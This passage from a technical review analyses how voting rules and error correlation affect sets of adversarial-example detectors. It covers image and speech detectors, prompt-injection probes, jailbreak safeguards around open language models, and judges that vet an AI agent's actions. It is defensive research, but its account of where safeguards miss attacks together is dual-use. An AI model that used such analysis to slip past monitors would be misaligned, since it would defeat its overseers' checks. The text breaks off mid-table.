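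A detector trained on one gradient attack can transfer almost completely to others. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on each of eight gradient attacks separately, using photographs of faces, and tested each version on all eight. The detector adapts CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and uses the image itself rather than the activations of the network under attack.

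Most of the 64 accuracies are above 98%. The detectors are weakest on an attack called TIPIM. On this attack, the detector trained on FGSM reached 94.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 84.4%, while the one trained on BIM had a macro-F1 of 89.0%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the attack and clean classes, so it is harder to inflate than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

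A single detector trained on TI-FGSM, a variant of FGSM, was at least 98.3% accurate on every attack in this test, including TIPIM. The choice of training attack mattered more than the number of detectors. However, the test leaves out Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, so it does not cover the hardest case in the earlier results.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) covers more varied attacks. Its detector protects three CLIP-style models, which classify an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. The detector compares each image with a fixed set of general descriptions, reduces the pattern of similarities to 43 numbers, and passes these to a small network.

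They trained a separate detector for each of five attacks, then tested the PGD detector on the other four attacks. The table shows AUROC percentages averaged over three models and three image collections.

| Attack under test | Detector trained on that attack | Detector trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| MI-FGSM, an iterative FGSM with momentum | 97.8 | 95.0 |
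| Carlini-Wagner | 98.1 | 94.5 |
| Flow, which shifts pixels around | 99.6 | 92.8 |

The PGD detector stays above 90 in every individual case, so the specialists improve on a detector that already works. The improvement is largest for Flow, which is the easiest of the four attacks for its own detector and the hardest for the PGD detector. This makes sense for an attack that warps the image instead of changing pixel values directly. A benign image outranks a Flow attack 0.4% of the time with the specialist and 7.2% of the time with the PGD detector.

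Carlini-Wagner is far easier to detect here than it was for Sperl and colleagues. One possible reason is that Vashagh and Razavi-Far set κ, the attack's confidence setting, to 10, and a confident mistake may leave a larger trace. They also use a different detector. They report only the PGD row of the cross-attack table, so their results do not show whether a Flow or Carlini-Wagner detector would detect PGD.

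AUROC can also overstate how well a detector transfers in practice, because it ignores where the threshold lies. In *FeatureLens* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 51 statistics of an image, such as the strength of its fine detail. One classifier trained on PGD reached an AUROC of 99.8 on Carlini-Wagner examples but an accuracy of 91.6%. It ranked attacks above benign images almost perfectly, but the threshold that suited PGD was wrong for Carlini-Wagner.

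Changing the threshold can fix that kind of failure, but it could not fully fix the kerasExC detectors. The FGSM detector catches 36% of Carlini-Wagner examples at a false-alarm rate of 19%. It can catch at most 36% at lower false-alarm rates and at most 100% at higher ones, so its AUROC is at most 0.19 × 0.36 + 0.81 × 1, or about 0.88, and probably well below that.

Yang and colleagues also tested an older detector, HSGL, which is closer to the design considered here because it uses activations. It groups inputs by which of the guarded network's units are switched on. Its accuracy was 98% to 99% when the training and test attacks matched, but averaged 84% to 86% on other attacks. AUROC fell by a similar amount, so moving the threshold would not have helped much.

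The results for each training attack were within about two points of these averages, so HSGL must have lost accuracy even between FGSM and PGD, where the detectors of Sperl and colleagues lost almost none. Yang and colleagues ran HSGL as a competitor to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its designers would have. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one detector will always work on closely related attacks.

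### Six types of prompt injection

For language models, *BASIS* reports a full cross-attack table. Its probes use attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. For each attention head, they measure the last token's attention to the developer's instructions as a share of its attention to instructions and outside data together. An injected command in the data tends to shift some heads' attention towards it.

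The experiment used the open model Qwen3-8B and six types of injection that attackers had not optimised against the probes. There was one probe per type, and testing each on all six types gave 36 combinations. The researchers repeated this in four settings that differed in the task and in how firmly the developer's instructions guarded against injections. AUROC was 1.000 in all 144 cases.

On this evidence, five of the six probes are redundant, but the test may be too easy to support further conclusions. An existing attention-based detector also scored 1.000 on the same model, and the paper calls detecting an injection "essentially trivial" for its method. Because every cell in the table has the maximum score, the results don't show which probes would fail first on harder attacks.

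The paper therefore also compares log-loss, which is high when a probe is confidently wrong and low when it is confidently right. Each probe had low loss on the types it was not trained on. A probe trained on all six types had the lowest loss, so varied training data improved the confidence scores even though AUROC could not rise further.

The result may not hold on harder benign inputs. The probes that Kale and Vishwanath tested often raised alarms at harmless notices formatted like an injection. A probe that responds to any instruction-like text in the data could transfer perfectly between types of injection and still raise such false alarms, so perfect transfer is useful only if the false-alarm rate on inputs like these notices stays low.

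### Reducing the set

The results do not support a fixed rule of one detector for each named attack. They support building the specialised detectors first, then keeping only those that the cross-attack table justifies:

1. Train a detector for each method several times, from different random starting weights. The variation between runs shows how large a gap between two detectors must be before it means anything.
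2. Test every detector on the same benign inputs and on several strengths of each attack. Include benign look-alikes.
3. Set all the detectors to the same false-alarm rate before comparing them. Otherwise, a detector that raises alarms freely will seem to transfer well.
4. Fill the table with detection rates and record AUROC alongside. A low detection rate with a high AUROC calls for a different threshold, not necessarily another detector.
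5. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points. A detector covers an attack if its detection rate is no more than five points below that of the attack's own detector.
6. Group attacks whose detectors all cover each other, and keep one detector per group. A sensible choice is the one with the best result on the attack it handles worst.
7. Check for one-way coverage between groups. If a detector from one group covers every attack in another, the second group does not need its own.
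8. Where no other detector covers an attack, keep its specialist.

For kerasExC, the published results allow a rough version of this, although the detectors' false-alarm rates differ. With a tolerance of five points, the set shrinks from five detectors to two, one for FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool and one for Carlini-Wagner. The DeepFool and BIM detectors are the best candidates for the first role, since each catches about 86% or more of the examples from each of the four attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. Carlini-Wagner needs its own detector because the best alternative catches 36% of its examples instead of 72%.

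For kerasExM, the same reasoning could leave only the Carlini-Wagner detector. Its F1 score on each of the other four attacks is at most about 0.03 below that of the attack's own detector. A builder who accepts that loss can drop the other four detectors, but shouldn't decide on F1 alone if false alarms would cause serious problems.

When a new attack appears, the maintainer can run the existing detectors on it before training another. If one of them already covers the attack, the maintainer only has to add it to the test set, grouped with the other attacks that detector covers. If none does, the maintainer needs to train a new detector and use a voting rule that can raise the combined alarm when only that detector fires.

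## What each voting rule does to detection and false alarms

For each voting rule, the same calculation gives the set's detection rate on an attack from the single detectors' detection rates on that attack, and the set's false-alarm rate from their false-alarm rates. Sperl and colleagues never ran a vote, so the figures below for their detectors are estimates computed from the individual rates.

### If the detectors err independently

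Let pᵢ be the share of inputs of one kind, say DeepFool examples, on which detector i raises an alarm. The detectors are independent if, among inputs of that kind, an alarm from one makes an alarm from another neither more nor less likely. Their probabilities then multiply. The any rule stays silent only when all N detectors do, and the unanimous rule needs all N to fire:

P(any) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

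P(unanimous) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N

The majority rule has no formula this short when the rates differ, but a builder can add the detectors one at a time. Let Q(m, j) be the probability of exactly j alarms from the first m detectors. Start with Q(0, 0) = 1 and apply

Q(m, j) = Q(m − 1, j) · (1 − pₘ) + Q(m − 1, j − 1) · pₘ

until all N are in. Adding up Q(N, j) for every j from k upwards gives the probability of at least k alarms.

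For five detectors that share one rate p, the majority rule works out to

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The majority rule raises rates above one half and lowers rates below it. If all detectors share the same rate, 86% becomes 98%, 50% stays at 50%, 33% drops to 20% and 17% drops to 4%. *Odds Law* (2026) bounds this effect for large groups. If each of n independent votes is right with a probability p above one half, the majority is right with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²). If p is below one half, that probability is at most exp(−2n(½ − p)²).

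False-alarm rates are usually far below one half, so the majority rule reduces them. It also reduces the detection rate for an attack that most of the detectors miss, and adding more detectors of the same kind lowers that rate further. If 25 independent detectors each catch 33% of an attack, the majority rule catches at most 24% of it. With 101 such detectors, it catches at most 0.3%.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

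Detectors that read the same activations are unlikely to be independent. Even so, the individual rates confine the result to a range.

| Rule | Lowest possible alarm rate | Highest possible alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The largest pᵢ | The sum of the pᵢ, capped at 1 |
| At least k alarms | (sum − (k − 1)) / (N − k + 1), floored at 0 | Sum / k, capped at 1 |
| Unanimous | Sum − (N − 1), floored at 0 | The smallest pᵢ |

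The any rule fires whenever the most active detector fires, so its rate is at least as high as that detector's. The two rates are equal if every other detector fires only on inputs where the most active one also fires. The any rule's rate reaches the sum of the detectors' rates if no two detectors ever fire on the same input. Under the unanimous rule, one silent detector is enough to stop the alarm, so the rule's silence rate is at most the sum of the detectors' silence rates, 1 − pᵢ.

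The share P of inputs that draw k or more alarms can't exceed the sum of the pᵢ divided by k. Over many inputs, the average number of alarms per input equals that sum, and the inputs with k or more alarms contribute at least kP to it. *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (2026) gives a similar proof for statistical tests and shows that, for N tests with the same error rate, no multiplier smaller than N/k is safe against every kind of dependence.

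Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, state that the false alarm rate under the majority rule is at most twice the individual rate, or 5/3 of it with five voters. They combine confidence intervals rather than alarms, but the same arithmetic applies if an interval that misses the true value is counted as a false alarm.

The factor of 5/3 means that a majority vote can raise more false alarms than any of its members. Suppose five detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 3%, and their false alarms always come in threes, with all ten possible trios equally common. Each detector belongs to six of the ten trios, so for each to fire on 3% of benign inputs, a trio must fire on 5% of them. Every trio is a majority, so the majority rule's false-alarm rate is 5%. It would be 3% if the five detectors were identical and 0.03% if they were independent. Gasparin and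 Ramdas expect the worst case to be uncommon in practice, and consider a result near the individual rate more likely when the voters are interchangeable.

When one detector's alarm rate is far above the rest, leaving it out of the calculation gives a tighter limit on the majority rule's alarm rate. A majority of five needs three alarms, so at least two must come from the other four detectors. The combined alarm rate therefore can't exceed half the sum of those four rates, however high the fifth detector's rate is.

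### Five pure specialists

Suppose each of five detectors catches 90% of its own attack and fires on 1% of everything else, whether benign inputs or the other four attacks. For an attack that one of them covers, independence gives

any: 1 − 0.10 × 0.99⁴ = 0.904

unanimous: 0.90 × 0.01⁴ = 0.000000009

For the majority rule, split the cases by whether the specialist fires. If it does, two of the other four must join it, which has a probability of 0.00059. If it doesn't, three of the four must fire, with a probability of 0.000004:

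majority: 0.90 × 0.00059 + 0.10 × 0.000004 = 0.0005

The any rule catches about 90% of the attacks, the majority rule about one in 1,900, and the unanimous rule almost none. Requiring just two alarms would still cut detection to 3.6%. Dependence between the detectors could raise the majority rule's detection rate to at most 2%, because the rule needs alarms from at least two of the four detectors not built for the attack, and half the sum of their rates is 2%.

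Under the any rule, five independent detectors that each have a 1% false alarm rate produce a combined rate of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The highest possible rate is 5%, so independence is close to the worst case. An attack that none of the five covers would also raise an alarm 4.9% of the time, the same rate as a benign input. A set of pure specialists therefore offers no protection against new methods, whichever of the three rules is used.

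Real detectors usually catch some of the other attacks too. The table keeps each detector's detection rate on its own attack at 90% and varies its rate on the other attacks, again assuming independence.

| Detection rate on other detectors' attacks | Any | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% | Under 0.001% |
| 10% | 93% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 98% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 99% | 65% | 6% |
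| 70% | 99.9% | 89% | 22% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

The majority rule matches the lone specialist's 90% detection rate only if each detector catches about 71% of the attacks it never trained on. At that rate, the detectors overlap so much that there is little reason to have five. The more specialised the detectors are, the more the design depends on the any rule, which requires detectors that rarely raise false alarms.

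### The five CIFAR-10 detectors

The kerasExC detectors of Sperl and colleagues are a mixed case, with four near-copies and one exception. The cross-attack results put their rates, in the order FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, at:

- 36%, 32%, 34%, 30% and 72% on Carlini-Wagner examples
- 87%, 86%, 85%, 86% and 64% on FGSM examples
- 19%, 16%, 17%, 16% and 24% on benign images

On Carlini-Wagner examples, independence gives

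any: 1 − 0.64 × 0.68 × 0.66 × 0.70 × 0.28 = 0.944

unanimous: 0.36 × 0.32 × 0.34 × 0.30 × 0.72 = 0.008

For the majority rule, adding the first four detectors one by one gives a probability of 0.401 for at least two alarms among them and 0.108 for at least three. Bringing in the Carlini-Wagner detector,

majority: 0.72 × 0.401 + 0.28 × 0.108 = 0.319

The same steps fill the other columns, and the two settings that have no name of their own:

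| Alarms required | Carlini-Wagner detected | FGSM detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any) | 94% | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| 2 | 69% | 99.6% | 23% |
| 3 (majority) | 32% | 96% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 8% | 77% | 0.5% |
| 5 (unanimous) | 0.8% | 35% | 0.02% |

As a quick check on the arithmetic, each column should add up to the sum of the five individual rates, apart from rounding. For Carlini-Wagner, the column total and the sum of the rates are both 2.04.

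None of the three rules looks good. The any rule catches nearly everything but flags almost two thirds of benign images. The majority rule raises few false alarms and catches nearly all FGSM examples, but it catches fewer than half as many Carlini-Wagner examples as the Carlini-Wagner detector does alone. The unanimous rule misses most examples of both attacks.

Much of this holds even if the alarms are not independent. The any rule's false-alarm rate must lie between 24% and 92%, and the majority rule's is at most 31%. The majority rule catches at least 72% of FGSM attacks, because it misses one only when three detectors are silent, and at least two of those must be among the four that seldom miss FGSM. On Carlini-Wagner, it catches at most 66%, half the sum of the other four detectors' rates (36 + 32 + 34 + 30), while the specialist alone catches 72%. The specialist also does better on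 the ResNet, where it catches 78% and the majority rule at most 71%.

Under the majority rule, four of the votes come from detectors that respond in nearly the same way. If those four were exact copies of one detector with their average rates, they would decide every vote, whatever the Carlini-Wagner detector's output. The set would then catch 33% of Carlini-Wagner examples and raise false alarms on 17% of benign images, the same rates as a single copy.

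Whether requiring two alarms is worthwhile depends on how often the detectors err together, and measuring that requires a count of joint alarms. The table's figures of 69% detection and 23% false alarms look like a good compromise. But with four exact copies, a lone alarm from the Carlini-Wagner detector could never meet the two-alarm requirement, and the rule would give the same 33% and 17%.

### One vote per group

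A builder who has grouped the attacks by coverage can give each group one vote. For kerasExC that means one vote for FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool together and one for Carlini-Wagner. With two votes, the majority rule requires both, which would lower detection to about 22% on Carlini-Wagner and 55% on FGSM if the DeepFool detector casts its group's vote. The builder therefore needs to combine the two votes with the any rule.

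For the larger group, the builder can keep one detector and drop the rest, or keep all four and count the group's vote as an alarm only when three of them agree. The estimates again assume that the detectors are independent.

| Scheme | Carlini-Wagner detected | FGSM detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner detector alone | 72% | 64% | 24% |
| Any of the five | 94% | Over 99.9% | 64% |
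| Majority of the five | 32% | 96% | 4.6% |
| DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner detector | 80% | 95% | 36% |
| Three of the other four, or Carlini-Wagner detector | 75% | 97% | 25% |

Dropping three detectors nearly halves the any rule's false alarms, but it also lowers detection by 14 percentage points on Carlini-Wagner and about five on FGSM. Part of that lost detection had little value, because the dropped detectors fire on benign images about half as often as on Carlini-Wagner examples.

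The bottom row looks even better, but it is the least reliable estimate. Its low false-alarm rate assumes that four nearly identical detectors make their mistakes on different images. If they make mistakes on the same images, the row becomes 81%, 95% and 37%, about the same as keeping only one of the four.

If the Carlini-Wagner detector can trigger an alarm alone, its own false alarms keep the combined rate at 24% or higher, however the detectors are grouped. Only a better Carlini-Wagner detector or a stricter threshold for it can lower that minimum.

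The choice of rule is easier on the digit networks, where the detectors are more accurate. On LeNet the five false-alarm rates add up to 9%, so the any rule's false-alarm rate can't exceed 9%, however the detectors depend on one another. The any rule also catches at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples, because the detector for that attack catches that many by itself. A majority vote would catch roughly 79% of them if the detectors were independent, so a maintainer who can accept 9% false alarms has no reason to use it.

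Defenders don't have to follow the convention of giving each detector an equal vote, even when they have little data. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) derives a way to combine the decisions of ready-made detectors when the defender has no training data.

### Two conflicting sets of error rates

These estimates use the paper's error rates, in which false alarms are more common than missed attacks. In the thesis, Sperl reports the reverse, and the detailed tables suggest that the two classes were swapped somewhere. The kerasExC detector trained on FGSM classifies 87% of attacks and 81% of benign images correctly in the paper, but 82% and 86% in the thesis. The figures for the other nine CIFAR-10 detectors are swapped in much the same way, though the match is looser for the ResNet.

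A detector's false-alarm rate should not depend on the attack under test, and the rates recovered from the cross-attack tables barely change with it, which supports the paper. The FGSM detector's rate is between 18.0% and 18.7% for all five attacks, and the Carlini-Wagner detector's is between 23.9% and 24.3%.

The F1 scores can't be based on benign images, rather than attacks, as the class to be found. If they were, the same arithmetic would mean that the FGSM detector passed 87% of the benign images in one test and 36% of the same images in another, while missing about 19% of every attack.

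The thesis lists a test accuracy of 79% for kerasExC instead of 89%, so Sperl may have retrained some networks between the two works. But the F1 scores for detectors on their own attacks agree to two decimal places, so a mix-up of the classes is the more likely explanation.

The conflict between the paper's and the thesis's rates affects the voting estimates more for the ResNet than for kerasExC. Under the any rule with independent detectors, the estimated false alarm rate for the ResNet is 79% using the paper's rates and 59% using the thesis's. For kerasExC, the estimates are 64% and 61%. All four are too high if a human has to review every alarm, so the any rule would be unusable in that setting for these photographs whichever source is right.

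### Ties, and a fault in the counting

A majority vote can tie only when the number of detectors is even. The builder then has to decide whether a tie raises an alarm, and published systems differ on this.

MindArmour, the security library for Huawei's deep-learning framework MindSpore, has a class for combining detectors of adversarial examples. The class accepts detectors built for any purpose and offers three policies. "Any" raises an alarm if at least one detector does, "all" requires every detector to raise one, and "vote" requires strictly more than half, so a tie raises no alarm. The example in the class's documentation combines two detectors and uses the default policy, "vote". More than half of two detectors is both of them, so a builder who copies the example gets the unanimous rule, the strictest of the three.

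The counting code also appears to contain a mistake. It expects each detector to return the positions of the suspicious inputs in a batch. But both detectors in MindSpore's example, the region-based one (*Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors.region_based_detector*) and the error-based one, return one entry per input, 1 for an alarm and 0 for none.

The combining class then treats those zeros and ones as positions. For example, if a detector flags the last two images in a batch of four, it returns 0, 0, 1, 1. The code adds one vote each to positions 0 and 1, which are the first two images, instead of to the last two. However large the batch, only the first two images can receive votes from these detectors. An alarm on a batch of one image would cause an error, because position 1 doesn't exist.

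An earlier version from MindSpore counts votes the same way. Adding the zeros and ones directly to the vote counts fixes the fault. A builder can catch this kind of fault in any voting code by running a batch in which only the third input is an attack, then checking that the code flags that input.

### Measured votes on speech recordings

Few studies have measured how vote thresholds compare, and an early one comes from speech recognition. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) defended a small network that recognises single spoken words. They attacked it with a genetic algorithm, which alters a recording by trial and selection, without gradients.

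The six detectors differ in the signal processing they use, not in the attack they target. Each one alters the recording, by compressing it, filtering it or shifting it between stereo channels, and raises an alarm if the network's output then changes to a different word. The experiment tested all six on the same attack, so it can show how the number of votes required affects the results, but not what happens when only one detector covers an attack.

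The researchers tried two thresholds. They call the first majority voting, but it needs only three alarms of six because they count a tie as an attack "to err on the side of security". MindArmour's policy would need four. For the second, they used half of the data to find the threshold with the best F1, which was two alarms. They tested both on 900 attacks and 900 benign recordings. They report precision and detection rate, which determine the false-alarm rate in the last column because the test set is evenly split.

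| Scheme | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector (Speex compression) | 93.7% | 88.5% | 0.910 | 6.0% |
| At least 3 of 6 alarms | 96.1% | 88.1% | 0.919 | 3.6% |
| At least 2 of 6 alarms | 93.5% | 91.2% | 0.924 | 6.3% |

Compared with the best single detector, requiring three alarms removed about 40% of the false alarms while detecting almost as many attacks. Requiring two caught a few more attacks with about the same number of false alarms. Both rules had a higher F1 than the seven score-based and trained combinations that Rajaratnam and colleagues tried on the same recordings. The gains are modest for a system that runs six detectors instead of one.

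If the detectors' errors were independent, the six individual rates would give 97% detection and 0.1% false alarms when three alarms are required. The experiment's measured rates were 88% and 3.6%, so false alarms were about 30 times as frequent as predicted. The detectors evidently go wrong on the same recordings. Among benign recordings that drew a false alarm with the two-alarm threshold, the network recognised only 40% of the words correctly, against 93% among the rest. If a recording is ambiguous to the network, its label is likely to change under several kinds of processing at once. The kerasExC estimates for the majority rule may well be too optimistic for the same reason.

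Rajaratnam and colleagues prefer the two-alarm threshold because of its F1 score, but note that a builder could weigh precision and detection differently. The lower threshold catches about 28 more attacks and raises about 25 more false alarms, out of 900 attack recordings and 900 benign ones. That is reasonable when attacks and benign recordings are equally common. If attacks made up 1% of the traffic, the lower threshold would be worth using only if a missed attack did roughly 90 times as much harm as a false alarm.

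*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then uses it to choose how many votes to require when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. The best threshold depends on those costs, on the voters' error rates for each kind of case, and on how much their errors coincide. When errors coincide, some error remains however many voters are added, so adding more detectors with the same blind spots can't make up for them.

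## Measuring how often the detectors err together

The voting estimates for the CIFAR-10 detectors assumed that the five detectors err independently. That is unlikely, because all five read the same dense-layer activations and learned what is normal from the same benign images. If a blurred photograph produces unusual activations, all five detectors receive them.

Detectors with nothing in common can also err together, because some inputs are hard for any detector. Suppose half of the attacks are easy and two detectors never miss them, while the other half are hard and each detector misses 40% of them, independently of the other. Each detector then misses 20% of all attacks. If their misses were independent across all attacks, both would miss 4% of attacks (20% × 20%), but they both miss 8% (half of 40% × 40%).

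### One number for the overlap

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that two detectors miss. Record each detector's result on each attack as 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two results is the share of attacks that both miss, minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a result that is 1 with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

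P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The identity holds exactly for any two detectors that examine the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed apply it to attacks that get past two safeguards. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to false statements that two models both accept.

Take one detector that misses 20% of attacks and another that misses 10%:

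ρ = 0: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

ρ = 0.5: 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.08

Under the any rule, adding the weaker detector to the stronger one cuts the miss rate from 10% to 2% if their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 8% if ρ = 0.5.

The same identity applies to false alarms, with false-alarm rates in place of miss rates. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 10%, both fire on 1% of benign inputs at ρ = 0 and on 5.5% at ρ = 0.5. The any rule's false-alarm rate is the sum of the two detectors' rates minus the rate at which both fire.

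| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, missed attacks | 2% | 8% |
| Any rule, false alarms | 19% | 14.5% |
| Unanimous rule, missed attacks | 28% | 22% |
| Unanimous rule, false alarms | 1% | 5.5% |

Overlap among false alarms helps the any rule and hurts the unanimous rule. Overlap among missed attacks does the opposite. The best pair of detectors for the any rule would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same benign inputs, so a builder needs to measure ρ separately for attacks and for benign inputs.

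A modest ρ can hide a complete overlap. Two detectors can't both miss more attacks than the better one misses alone, so ρ can't exceed

ρ_max = (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

For miss rates of 20% and 10%, the maximum ρ is 0.08 / 0.12, or 0.67. A ρ of 0.5 is therefore three quarters of the way to total overlap. Gorbett and colleagues report both ρ and ρ divided by this maximum.

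With three or more detectors, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the result of a vote. Suppose three detectors each catch half of the attacks and every pair has ρ = 0. If all three are fully independent, the any rule catches 87.5% of attacks, the majority rule 50% and the unanimous rule 12.5%. The rates and correlations are the same if a quarter of the attacks raise no alarm and each of the three pairs fires without the third detector on another quarter, but the any and majority rules then both catch 75% and the unanimous rule catches nothing. The builder therefore has to count how often each combination of detectors fires.

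### Correlations measured on other detectors

Sperl and colleagues published no counts of joint alarms, so evidence on how much detectors overlap has to come from other systems. Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of 15 open language models to judge whether a statement is true. The probes' errors had an average correlation of 0.28 across pairs of models, compared with 0.25 for errors in the models' written answers. Two probes both accepted 9.1% of false statements, compared with 13.3% for two written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate.

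Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because shared errors in the identity also depend on the product p₁p₂, so a less correlated partner can fail to reduce them if it makes more mistakes.

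These probes look for falsehoods rather than attacks, and the two probes in each pair read different networks. Five attack detectors that all read one network have more in common, so their errors could well be more strongly correlated.

An activation probe seems to overlap less with a detector that reads the text than two text-reading detectors do with each other. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned to judge the conversation. They ran all three on jailbreak attempts by human testers seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's was lower than the rank correlation between the two classifiers' scores, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the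 larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe and the external classifier make more independent errors. Rank correlation is only indirect evidence, because it compares how two detectors order the attempts, not which attempts both miss at their working thresholds. Their system also averages scores instead of counting votes. Still, the result suggests that adding a detector that reads text to five activation detectors might help more than adding a sixth activation detector.

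*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar difference between kinds of detector in how often they miss the same cases. It tests checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. One check is a list of 174 text-matching rules, and the others are language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two judges each missed 10.5%, and both missed 5.2%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, so ρ is about 0.43. The rule list missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the list and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

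Yang also found that improving one check may not improve the set. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but a set of three judges already stopped every action that the new rules caught. No attacker adapted to the checks in the experiment, so these correlations describe a fixed collection of actions.

### Intrusion detectors in pairs

The most detailed joint counts come from a network security study, *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems* (Algaith, Elia and colleagues, 2017). Researchers at City, University of London and the University of Coimbra ran nine configurations of four intrusion detectors on the same traffic to three web applications. The attacks were SQL injections, which hide database commands in a web request. The researchers applied both a one-of-two rule (any) and a two-of-two rule (unanimous) to each of the 36 possible pairs of configurations.

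Five of the nine configurations are the ACD monitor set to different thresholds. It looks for unusual distributions of characters in the web server's log. The others are GreenSQL, which watches database queries; Scalp, which looks for known attack patterns in the log; and two versions of Snort, which looks for known attack patterns in network traffic. None of them reads a neural network's activations, and the builders did not divide them by attack method.

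A companion technical report with the same title, by Algaith (2017), gives the counts for every pair. On the smallest application, MyReferences, a single configuration caught 35% of the 136 attacks on average. The average pair caught 57% when one alarm was enough and 13% when both were required. The false alarm rate on the 45 benign requests was about 5% for a single configuration, roughly double that for a pair when one alarm was enough, and below 1% when both were required.

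Algaith and colleagues estimate that, averaged over all three applications, the one-of-two rule raised detection by around 60% and lowered specificity, the share of benign requests that raise no alarm, by around 10%. These appear to be relative changes, since a rise from 35% to 57% is 22 percentage points but about 60% in relative terms.

The averages hide large differences between pairs. In the table, the last two columns follow from the published counts.

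| Tools A and B | Application | Attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD at 3, Snort with custom rules | MyReferences | 136 | 53 | 56 | 10 | 22 | −0.36 |
| ACD at 3, GreenSQL | phpBB | 245 | 192 | 91 | 45 | 71 | −0.54 |
| ACD at 10, Scalp | TikiWiki | 76 | 61 | 60 | 53 | 48 | 0.39 |
| ACD at 1, ACD at 3 | phpBB | 245 | 16 | 192 | 16 | 13 | 0.14 |

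The negative correlations mean that the tools caught the same attacks less often than independent tools would. ACD and Snort each caught about 60% of the attacks on MyReferences, and at least one of them caught 93%. Requiring an alarm from both cut detection to 27%. Algaith and colleagues found the largest gains from pairs like this one, in which the two tools monitor different parts of the system.

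The stricter of the two ACD versions missed every attack that the more sensitive one missed, so adding it detects no additional attacks. Their ρ is only 0.14 because their miss rates are so unequal that no higher correlation is possible. In all ten pairs of ACD versions, on all three applications, the one-of-two rule missed exactly as many attacks as the more sensitive version alone.

On phpBB's 97 benign requests, the same two versions raised 61 and 31 false alarms. The any rule raised 61 and the unanimous rule 31. With independent errors, the any rule would have raised about 72 and the unanimous rule about 20, so complete overlap spared the any rule about 11 false alarms and cost the unanimous rule the same number. (For MyReferences, the report lists 11 and 7 false alarms for these versions but 15 for the any rule. Two thresholds on one score can't produce that, so the entry is probably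 a mistake.)

The four near-identical CIFAR-10 detectors are more like the ACD versions than like the pairing of ACD with Snort, but their individual rates aren't enough to tell whether they also miss the same images.

The intrusion data are from 2010 and cover one type of attack. *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth* (Algaith, 2019) extends the comparison to larger sets of detectors, with any, majority and unanimous rules.

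### Seven safeguards around a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed their seven safeguards around each of two open models, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7B. The test requests were 100 harmful prompts from a public benchmark and 100 benign prompts matched to them in subject. The safeguards use different mechanisms, so this is not a test of one detector per attack:

- A likelihood filter blocks text that the model finds improbable.
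- A token-anomaly statistic looks for odd tokens without using a model.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies prompts and responses.
- One linear probe reads activations from a middle layer, and another reads an early layer.
- A system prompt encourages the model to refuse.
- A perturbation aggregator makes several copies of the prompt with some characters changed, runs the model on each, and returns a response from the majority, whether that is to refuse or to comply.

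The system prompt and the aggregator alter what the model generates, while the other five determine whether to block. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filter, the statistic and the probes to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions, but the blocking rate differed on other benign prompts.

They tested the five blocking safeguards on three forms of each harmful request. Plain requests are unchanged. Suffix attacks add the same optimised string of tokens to every request. Fluent attacks put ordinary sentences in front of the request, and a search finds the combination that works best. On Vicuna, the safeguards blocked these shares:

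| Safeguard | Fluent | Suffix | Plain |
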